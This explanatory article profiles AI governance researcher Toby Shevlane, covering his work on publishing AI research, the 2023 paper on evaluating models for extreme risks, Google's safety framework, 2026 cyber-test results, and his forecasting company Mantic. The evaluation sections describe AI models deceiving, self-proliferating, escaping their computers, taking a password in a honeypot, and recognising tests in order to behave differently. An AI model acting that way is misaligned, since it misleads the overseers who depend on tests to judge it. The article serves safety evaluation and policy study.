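# Toby Shevlane: work on sharing AI research, testing dangerous models and AI forecasting

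## Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the first work with Allan Dafoe

Toby Shevlane is chief executive of Mantic, a London company that builds AI forecasting software, and a researcher in AI governance, the study of how scientists, companies and governments should control the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). His first degree was in law. In 2019 he joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, while working on a doctorate at the university about how AI researchers share their work. On 25 April 2022 he became a research scientist at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. His thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence*, followed in 2023. He spent two and a half years at DeepMind, according to his profile on the start-up directory Founder Lodge, and while there was lead author of a 2023 paper on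 testing AI models for extreme risks. He co-founded Mantic with Ben Day, who has a Cambridge PhD in machine learning. The company launched publicly in August 2025 with $4 million of early investment, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025).

### How AI researchers share their work

Shevlane's early research starts from the fact that AI researchers routinely give away much of what they make. In a typical project, researchers train a model, change something about its training or design, and measure whether the result does better on standard tests. They then write a paper of about eight pages and submit it to a conference such as NeurIPS, the most prestigious in the field, where other scientists judge it on scientific merit. Once the paper is out, anyone may use its ideas as long as they cite it.

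Along with the paper, researchers upload the code that trained and tested the model to public sites such as GitHub. Sometimes a stranger can run that code and end up with nearly the same model. But training a large model can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more, and in those cases the field generally expects researchers to release the model weights too. Weights are the numbers, sometimes billions of them, that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. Training produces them, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

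Researchers have good scientific reasons to share code and models. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane compares code to a biologist's lab notebook, since it lets others repeat the experiment, and points out that the best description of a model is the model itself. Researchers also have career reasons to share, because laboratories hire and promote on publications and reviewers favour papers that link to their code. There are exceptions, such as datasets that Google and Facebook keep private, but sharing was the default, and the norm gave no particular role to risks to society. Shevlane says AI systems therefore left the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treated them as scientific results when they were also working machines.

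The main alternative is an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers and get the answers back. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can set rules, watch for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules. A developer that puts its weights on the internet has no such control over people who have downloaded them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered its language model GPT-3 through an API in 2020.

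### From law to AI governance

Shevlane's personal page lists a BA in law from Cambridge, an Oxford master's degree in evidence-based social intervention and policy evaluation, and a post as judicial assistant in the Court of Appeal for England and Wales. He took his DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in the Faculty of Law's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies, supervised by Bettina Lange. The Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the doctorate, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, added some money near the end. The socio-legal setting suited the subject because hardly any law governed how AI researchers published, so he studied the informal rules by interviewing people who followed or broke them.

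He also worked part time at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Allan Dafoe founded in 2018 while he was associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford. By its own account, GovAI grew out of two earlier groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017. In its first years it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary Oxford research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. GovAI's annual report for 2019, the year Shevlane arrived, listed seven core researchers, with Dafoe as director. In 2021 the centre left the university and became an independent non-profit, after Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind and Oxford would not let him hold both posts.

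### Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe's paper of early 2020 grew out of a dispute over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model, which could write passable news stories and product reviews, in February 2019. It held back the weights of the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker first and the public later.

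*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) shows that OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released it because they reasoned that malicious actors could easily make their own and that defenders need to know the attack. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous, but later accepted that they were and saw the danger as a reason for more openness. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, complained that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

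These are reasonable arguments about software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe spend most of the paper working out which facts determine whether they also hold for AI. They limit themselves to asking whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces deliberate misuse on balance. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that publication helps attackers would not settle whether to publish.

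Publication helps attackers only if it gives them something they would otherwise lack. Some could make the discovery themselves or get it from other attackers, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. They may not understand a paper, or may lack the money and skills it requires, though a published defence can sometimes teach them how to get round it. Those who gain most are therefore the ones who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. Which attackers these are depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps a skilled team that could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps weaker groups, since a strong one could rebuild the program from the paper, and model weights help anyone who cannot afford the training.

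Researchers often use the excuse that their own paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to leave this out of the decision and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. This is the most contestable step in the paper. It rules out an excuse that every laboratory could use at once, but no one could make the whole field choose anything, and a group that holds back alone may bear the drawbacks of secrecy and prevent very little. The Brown students had made more or less that point with their copy of GPT-2.

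Publication can help defenders by giving them ideas for a solution or by alerting them to a danger they had missed. The warning helps little if the misuse was already obvious. Enough people must then work on the problem, an effective defence must be possible, and it must reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can fix its code centrally, but a change to locks or social habits needs millions of people to act.

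Nearly all of these factors favour disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy offers less protection. That makes a reasonable case for telling the public, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix.

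Publishing looks riskier in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal. Some viruses resist vaccination, which makes research on them harder to use for defence. The design of a uranium centrifuge is the extreme case, because it helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours protect themselves.

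Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is less like software than AI researchers assumed. AI automates things that people do, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social life, which cannot be patched as software can. The usual answer is to detect AI-generated material automatically, but attackers can train against a detector. When the Grover team filtered their model's articles through their detection system, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector then trained on many of them. The defenders are often large technology companies such as Facebook, which have their own researchers and are the most likely to reach an insight without help, so they have less to gain from its publication. A few hostile states might also reach it, but most wrongdoers would not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in "a significant fraction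 of cases", and more often than in computer security.

### A cloned voice, factor by factor

The paper's best example is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. Shevlane and Dafoe use it to show why such attacks are hard to defend against, but it can also illustrate their whole scheme. Suppose a laboratory has built a better voice-cloning model and is deciding what to release.

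A gang of fraudsters is unlikely to invent speech synthesis independently, and a research paper alone would not help them much. Working model weights with a simple interface would, because the gang would then need only a recording of the victim's voice. For defenders, publication has limited value as a warning once newspapers have reported such a fraud. A system that flags cloned voices is possible in principle, but it might have to monitor private calls, use a lot of computing power and sometimes flag real people by mistake. People also rely on recognising each other by voice, and few would want to give that up to remove the weakness.

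So far the example favours the attacker, though defence is more feasible than in the centrifuge example. A company can require its staff to ring back on a known number before they send money, which takes little effort. But every firm has to adopt the habit separately and keep to it when staff are busy. The laboratory also has more than two options. It could publish its findings and a detection tool but keep the weights private, which would hinder fraudsters more than the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing different forms of release in this way. Shevlane later argued for one such middle course, "structured access", which means giving people controlled use of a system without handing it over.

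### When AI finds the software flaws

Dafoe's own work can be used to argue against the paper. In a 2019 article, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, he and Ben Garfinkel, a colleague at the centre, asked what happens as both sides in a conflict invest more. According to GovAI's summary, simple models of invasions and cyberattacks suggest that extra investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender once it is high enough. For software, the intuition is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough will close nearly all of those an attacker could have found. AI that finds flaws makes the search easier for both sides. On this view, a whole branch of AI research should favour defence, and it is a mistake to treat AI and software as separate cases.

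The objection holds only if flaws are repaired as fast as they are discovered. After a tool reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, write a patch that breaks nothing else and get users to install it. If AI tools find flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them, the number of known but unfixed flaws grows, and an attacker with a similar tool can find most of the same ones. In that case, every flaw may be fixable, but there are too few people to fix them all. The supply of such people is one of the factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's scheme.

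A backlog of that kind counts against the objection, because easier searching has not yet made anyone safer. It also weakens the contrast that Shevlane and Dafoe drew in 2020 between software and other areas of AI misuse. They treated software as the easier case because they assumed that patches come quickly. If patches are slow, software is harder to protect than they supposed, and so closer to the other cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result can still hold, since the defender's advantage it describes applies only at high levels of investment, but that investment would have to cover repairs as well as searches.

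### Shorter pieces from 2020

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote together twice more that year. When NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's possible effects on society, they and Carolyn Ashurst wrote a guide with four others for researchers who had never written such a statement. GovAI reported that the guide received more than 14,000 views, compared with roughly 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference.

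In the other piece, *Contact tracing apps can help stop coronavirus. But they can hurt privacy*, first published in the Washington Post, Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2020) explained a joint proposal from Apple and Google for tracing infections without a central record of who had met whom. Each phone would swap temporary pseudonyms with phones nearby and remember the ones it received. If its owner tested positive, it would upload the pseudonyms it had recently used, and other phones would check their own lists for a match. Anyone who looked at the database would see only meaningless names. Their institute called this sort of design "structured transparency", meaning careful control over who can see what, when and how. They did not think it would solve everything. The security researcher Ross Anderson doubted that enough people would sign up, and no design could remove the privacy problem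 in an app that sends the police to the door of someone who breaks quarantine.

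## Google DeepMind and the testing of models for extreme risks

In his doctoral research, Shevlane studied laboratories that had to decide how to share models whose dangers they could mostly only guess at. In his next job, at DeepMind, he helped to measure those dangers. He had finished a draft of his thesis when he joined in April 2022, according to the thesis's closing declaration of interests, but later made additions in response to comments from his examiners and supervisor. Four of the people he interviewed worked for DeepMind or elsewhere in Alphabet.

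According to Mantic, Shevlane became a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-led a team that designed experiments to test the dual-use capabilities of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Dual-use capabilities, such as finding software flaws, can be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

The paper that Shevlane led in May 2023 had 21 authors, some of whom he had worked with before. Allan Dafoe, his co-author at Oxford, was by then at Google DeepMind and is listed last. Ben Garfinkel, who had written with them both about contact tracing, took part from GovAI. Ten of the authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, and included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. The credits of Google's 2024 safety framework list Shevlane with three of the DeepMind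 authors, Sebastian Farquhar, Mary Phuong and Lewis Ho, and with Matthew Aitchison, a research engineer who later joined Mantic.

### What counts as an extreme risk

Developers in 2023 already tested their models for bias, toxic language, false statements and copied text, but very few tests covered the ability to cause harm on a huge scale. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wanted to fill this gap. They worried that a company could build a dangerous model without trying to, because models pick up skills in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw.

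"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks as those that would be extremely large in scale, even relative to how widely people use the model. Scale can be judged by damage, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental losses. It can also be judged by disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a serious decline in public debate, or a widespread loss of power by the public and governments. Disruption is much harder to measure than deaths or financial losses. For example, it is hard to tell how much a model has damaged public debate, and harder still to design a test that would predict such damage.

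The paper leaves out models that simply do important jobs badly, since ordinary accuracy tests can catch those. It also leaves out risks that depend mostly on wider social and economic forces, because testing a single model reveals little about them. For the remaining risks, it lists nine dangerous capabilities.

| Capability | What a model that has it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit software flaws, then move through a network and avoid detection |
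| Deception | Construct believable lies, keep track of what to hide, and impersonate a person |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain influence among many rivals |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
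| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, or greatly speed up the people who build them |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell training, testing and real use apart |
| Self-proliferation | Escape from its computers, earn money and rent hardware to run other AI systems |

The worst cases would probably combine several of these capabilities. A model may not need all of them itself, because its user, a hired worker or another AI system might supply what is missing. Some of the capabilities are also useful. The paper's example under political strategy is a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs, and a year later Shevlane co-founded a company to build AI for this kind of forecasting.

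### Ability and inclination

The paper distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its capabilities to cause harm. To test for hacking ability, researchers might give a model a practice network and tell it to break in. To test its alignment, they might give it a routine office task that it could finish faster by breaking into a colleague's account, and see whether it does.

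Alignment evaluations test whether a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems against people. They also test whether it resists malicious users trying to access its dangerous capabilities.

Google DeepMind's *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary for general readers, repeats the paper's rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it has capabilities sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or poorly aligned. Such a model counts as highly dangerous even if it behaves well in tests. Good behaviour only helps the developer argue that releasing the model is safe anyway.

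That caution makes sense because alignment is much harder to establish. A model that breaks into a network once has shown that it can, but it could behave well in a thousand runs and still misbehave later. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says it does not object to being shut down, which reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. They want researchers to test models in as many settings as possible, partly by having AI systems write the tests, and to use honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They also want researchers to study a model's weights and internal activity for signs of its goals.

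A model may also fail a capability test only because the testers did not find the right approach. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it perform much better. Testers therefore need to experiment with prompts and extra training before they conclude that a model lacks a skill.

### One model from training to release

An example illustrates the paper's proposals for training, deployment, transparency and security. Suppose a laboratory plans a general-purpose model that will be especially good at programming. It first tests its previous model and some small experimental ones for cyber-offence. The larger experimental models are better at finding software flaws, so the researchers forecast that the full model will be able to write working attacks. That forecast goes into a risk assessment, which managers read before they approve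 the training run. In a mature system, an outside auditor or a regulator might also have to approve it.

The laboratory goes ahead with the training run and repeats its tests at regular intervals. Halfway through, the model begins to break into practice networks, and in one honeypot it takes a password it doesn't need. The laboratory pauses the run. It can investigate the cause, change the training data or tasks, or settle for a smaller model. It should not simply train the model on the test it failed, since that might improve only the score. The paper advises developers to expect such interruptions, have other work ready for the idle computers and avoid firm promises about release dates.

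Suppose the changes stop the password-stealing but leave the hacking ability, which is closely tied to programming skill. Under the rule of thumb, the laboratory now needs very strong controls against misuse and very good evidence of alignment. Its own evaluators test the model first, ideally reporting to the company's leaders rather than to the team that built it. Outside researchers then test it through an API, which is a form of structured access, and independent auditors judge whether release would be safe. Because this testing takes time, the paper suggests that regulation or industry standards could set a minimum period for it.

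The laboratory might decide not to release the model at all. In this example, it first gives access to a few security companies, filters the model's answers and restricts the tools the model can use. It allows wider access as evidence of safety builds up. If a customer finds an unexpected use for the model, or the developers connect it to a new tool, the laboratory tests it again and can withdraw it. The laboratory's own programmers may also have to wait for test results, because a model that helps write the company's code could slip subtle flaws into it.

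Throughout the process, the laboratory tells other developers and regulators about alarming results, shares its risk assessment before release and shows policymakers what the model can do. It also has to protect the model from outside attackers and the laboratory's own staff, and its systems from the model. To do this, it isolates the machines, controls their network access, requires two people to authorise changes and prepares a way to disable the model quickly.

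The company that wants to sell the model still makes most of these decisions. Shevlane and colleagues say policymakers could require external audits and write such tests into law, but they name no score that should stop a release, saying only that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause training. A company under commercial pressure could follow the whole process and still decide that its results were not concerning enough to act on.

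### What testing can miss

Shevlane and his co-authors, several of them from companies that would have to run these tests, acknowledge that the tests have limits. Researchers may fail to imagine how a model could cause harm. The world around the model may change, for instance when someone releases a tool that makes it more powerful. Some capabilities appear only in large models, so tests on small experimental ones would miss them. Few outside auditors existed in 2023. A clean result could give a company false confidence, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

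Testing can also do harm, partly for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe gave in 2020. A published result may show hostile governments that an attack is possible. Other people can use a dataset of dangerous tasks to train a model to perform them, and reuse methods that bring out a hidden capability. The paper therefore advises caution about sharing any of these. However, outsiders cannot properly check a test without seeing its data and methods.

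Sharing results between companies may make safety worse, since a developer that learns it has fallen behind may rush to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers report alignment problems promptly, but report capabilities only when they pass a high threshold, and hold back the details until release. They also worry that companies will train models to pass the tests, which they compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and they propose keeping some tests private. Even then, if developers keep discarding models that fail, the field may come to favor training methods that produce models good at looking safe.

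### The Gemini tests and Google's safety framework

Google DeepMind was already testing for manipulation when the paper came out. Phuong led a project called "Make-me-say", a game in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The company's technical report *Gemini* (2023) later described tests in four areas and cited Shevlane's paper when introducing them.

For cyber-offence, the testers gave the models a command line and "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The strongest models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled when a task needed longer exploration and planning. The testers also studied persuasion and deception in one-to-one conversations with human volunteers. For self-proliferation, they gave AI agents difficult tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves,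 and the agents were not close to succeeding at most of them. In tests of situational awareness, models that were given no hints generally did not notice and use opportunities to alter the computer systems around them.

These results are reassuring for models of that period, but they cover only part of the 2023 list. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) explains that Google DeepMind chose what to test by trying to foresee harms and by monitoring real incidents. Incidents are a poor guide to catastrophes that have not yet happened, so choosing which extreme risks to test for depends heavily on foresight.

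The 2023 paper had left open which results should trigger a response, and the company took up that question in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced a set of rules built around thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* credits eight people as its developers and Dafoe as one of its leaders. Shevlane appears in a longer list of people whom Google thanks for their contributions, so he was not one of the main authors.

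The framework sets seven "critical capability levels" across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One of the cybersecurity levels is the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations. Google aimed to test its models after every three months of further training and after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods and data. The tests should give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If the right protections are not ready, Google says it will pause development or release, or add measures such as more precise tests.

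An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, compares the framework with similar policies from Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework's wording partly supports the criticism. Google "aimed" to have it working by early 2025 and was still "exploring" when to alert outside bodies and how to involve independent experts. The 2023 paper had gone further and suggested compulsory external audits.

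The framework itself partly answers these complaints, since Google described its rules as exploratory and expected them to change substantially. Google listed AI systems that act against people as a subject for later versions, and the second version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Google DeepMind (2025) again named Dafoe among the leaders of that update. The revision responds well to complaints about what the framework covers, but it does less to answer the complaint that the framework is weak, which depends on how firmly Google has committed to acting.

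The first version notably omits persuasion, even though Google had already tested Gemini for it. None of the seven levels covers serious damage to public debate, which the 2023 paper had also counted as an extreme risk. There is a reasonable case for putting cyberattacks and biological weapons first, because they can lead more directly to mass harm.

### The evidence of late 2026

Tests of cyber-offence have since produced much more worrying results. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. They succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security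 review and nobody had planted a way in. In April, the institute's best reported result came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability but means the result does not describe the version available to the public. The more important limitations are that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company might still stop it.

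Even with those caveats, this is the kind of evidence that Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to have. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The results also support the paper's warning about forecasts, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score on this network gave no sign of how well the next model would do. Two models now solve the test every time, so it cannot measure further progress.

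OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November even though it had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The 2023 rule of thumb allows such a release if the safeguards and the evidence of alignment are strong enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards and its use inside the company, so much of the reporting that the 2023 paper recommended now takes place, though OpenAI still made the decision to release the model.

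Outside testing led OpenAI to change the model before release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version, with its separate biological filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. The model had already refused them all with its full safeguards on, so the change strengthened a second layer of protection. However, a perfect score on the test that prompted the change is weak evidence about how the model would handle other dangerous requests, which is why the 2023 paper called for developers to be tested on questions they had not seen.

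The alignment evidence is less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Shevlane and colleagues had listed this ability as a dangerous capability in 2023, because a model with it can behave differently once the test is over. The finding does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra did so, but good behaviour from a model that may recognise a test is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from one that can't.

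The same doubt does not apply to a successful break-in, because a model cannot get into a network merely by knowing it is being tested. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model might have held back. To assess alignment, researchers will need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, drawn from its internal workings and its behavior in real use.

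## Mantic and AI forecasting

Shevlane and Ben Day founded Mantic in London in 2024, after Shevlane left Google DeepMind. Day, the chief technology officer, had been head of research at Foresight Data Machines, where he developed AI to improve steel production, and a research consultant on drug development at Relation Therapeutics, according to Mantic. Mantic raised its $4 million in a pre-seed round, the small first investment that many start-ups receive. Tech.eu reported that the London venture capital firm Episode 1 led the round and that DRW and several individual investors joined it.

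Mantic works on judgmental forecasting, which means predicting events through research and reasoning when there is too little data for a statistical model. One of the company's examples, which UK Tech News (2025) repeated, is whether Iran will close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027. There is no long series of past closures to extrapolate from, so a forecaster has to read about the dispute, weigh what both sides might do and estimate the probability of a closure.

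Experts have a poor reputation for forecasting. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed deeply about the course of the Cold War, and wondered what "expert" could mean. Tetlock later ran contests that identified a small number of people who consistently predicted well, whom he called superforecasters.

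Shevlane and Day argue for automating forecasting because skilled forecasters have had little influence on how large companies and governments plan. Price is one obvious reason. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and means waiting weeks. Mantic says it aims to reach superhuman accuracy and so "radically improve decision-making". Shevlane has also argued that forecasting is a good test of whether language models reason or, as critics say, merely repeat their training data, since no model can have trained on an event that has not happened yet.

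### From a question to a probability

Mantic's team described its two-stage contest system in March 2026 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. First, AI agents search for information relevant to the question. For "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", they would look for news of the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the health of the Venezuelan economy. A second language model then makes the prediction from a summary of the research.

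The second model sets out scenarios that could lead to the event and gives each one a weight and a curve for when the event would happen. The weighted curves add up to a single curve that shows the chance of the event by any date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model puts 60% of the weight on a scenario in which Washington has almost decided to strike, with an 80% chance of an attack before the deadline, and 40% on a long standoff, with a 15% chance. The forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.54, or 54%. Because the combined curve never falls, a later deadline can't get a lower probability than an earlier one within the same forecast.

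Mantic uses backtesting to find out whether a change to its system helps, which is quicker than entering a contest and waiting months for the results. The team gives the system past questions with only the information that existed on the forecast date, and scores the answers at once. This works only if the system sees nothing from after that date. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the Mantic team describes a copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history, 1.32 terabytes of text, in which an agent can search the encyclopedia as it stood on any past day. The team stores news and economic data in the same way. If it had fetched everything from outside services during training, the limits on those services would have made a single run take about nine years.

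A dated archive doesn't prevent a language model from using information about the event that it learned in training. For the March tests, Mantic therefore compared only models whose training data ended before the test contest began.

### Scoring a forecast

Metaculus, the forecasting platform whose contests Mantic enters, gives forecasts on yes-or-no questions a "baseline score" of 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. Giving the true outcome a probability of 100% earns 100, and giving it 50% earns 0. On the Venezuela question, a forecast of 54% would score about 11 if the answer turned out to be yes and about −12 if it turned out to be no. A forecast of 40% would score about −32 for yes and about 26 for no.

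The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 54% scores 0.46², or about 0.21, and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The Brier and baseline scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a baseline score of about −564. The baseline score has no lower limit.

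Both rules reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the average Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21 and one who says 90% averages 0.25.

That advantage shows up only over many questions. The Mantic team simulated 250 outcomes and scored an accurate forecast against an overconfident one. The overconfident forecast scored better 60% of the time, but the accurate one had a much better average score because the overconfident one did very badly when it was wrong. A good score on a single question is therefore almost no evidence of skill.

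### Two training experiments

Before 2026, Mantic used general-purpose models from other companies in contests. In the March experiment, Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the Mantic team tested whether a model trained specifically to forecast would do better. They started with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, and about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?"

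The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and the Brier score determined the reward for each forecast. The team also tried a logarithmic score, but training was less stable, possibly because that score can vary widely.

On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's average baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, just above that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models. Simply answering 18.8% to every question, the share that resolved yes in the previous contest, would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's research summaries and scenario method, the model gained only 3 points from training instead of 7, and its score stayed below that of the untrained model with those tools.

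The trained model was also useful because it made different mistakes from the other models. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini tended to give similar forecasts, so combining those two added little.

Mantic ran these tests itself, and Thinking Machines Lab, which published them, sells the training service that Mantic used. The model could also have picked up hints in training about how 2025 turned out, because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions date from the middle of that period. The team decided against a newer set of test questions because they thought its quality was lower. They may well be right, but an outside tester would have had less at stake in the choice.

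In the more ambitious November experiment, the Mantic team trained Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, to do both the research and the prediction. They soon ran short of questions. About 848,000 numerical questions had resolved on three large platforms during 2026, but only about 3,900 were left after the team removed duplicates, trivia, and questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices. So they had language models write 45,000 new questions from the news. One was how many vessels Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf.

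To reduce the effect of luck, the team based the reward partly on what happened and partly on a reference forecast from several leading models. This makes the training signal steadier, but it may teach the new model to repeat those models' mistakes.

On 200 test questions, the trained model was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. All the test forecasts fell after 15 September 2026, when the model's original training data ended, a cleaner design than in March. Mantic published the results on 24 November, so every question must have resolved within about ten weeks.

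### Contests with people

The Metaculus Cup is a recurring forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. Mantic first entered in summer 2025 and came eighth. Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, called this impressive but said people were still better in general. He estimated AI would match or beat the best of them by 2029. In autumn 2025, Mantic came fourth out of 539. It beat the community prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts, and most of the professionals who took part.

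In summer 2026 Mantic and one other AI system finished ahead of all the more than 600 human entrants, the first time any AI had done so. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows Mantic only in fifth place on 20 August, behind two people and two other AI systems. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Mantic's competitor Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 he thought they were close.

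Shevlane had expected this sooner than most. In a podcast interview with de Neufville (*Telling the Future*, 13 November 2025), he predicted that within a few months it would "no longer be clear that systems like Mantic are below" the human professionals. His prediction can be checked against a different contest, FutureEval, in which Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that no bot can copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season. A score of zero would mean equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

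| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Nothing in the first four seasons suggested that the bots were catching up, so Shevlane's prediction was bold. The spring contest opened in January, less than two months after his prediction. Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for that season's gap at −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero, and the summer gap was smaller. He was right about the bots as a team, and Turan's date of 2029 now looks too cautious.

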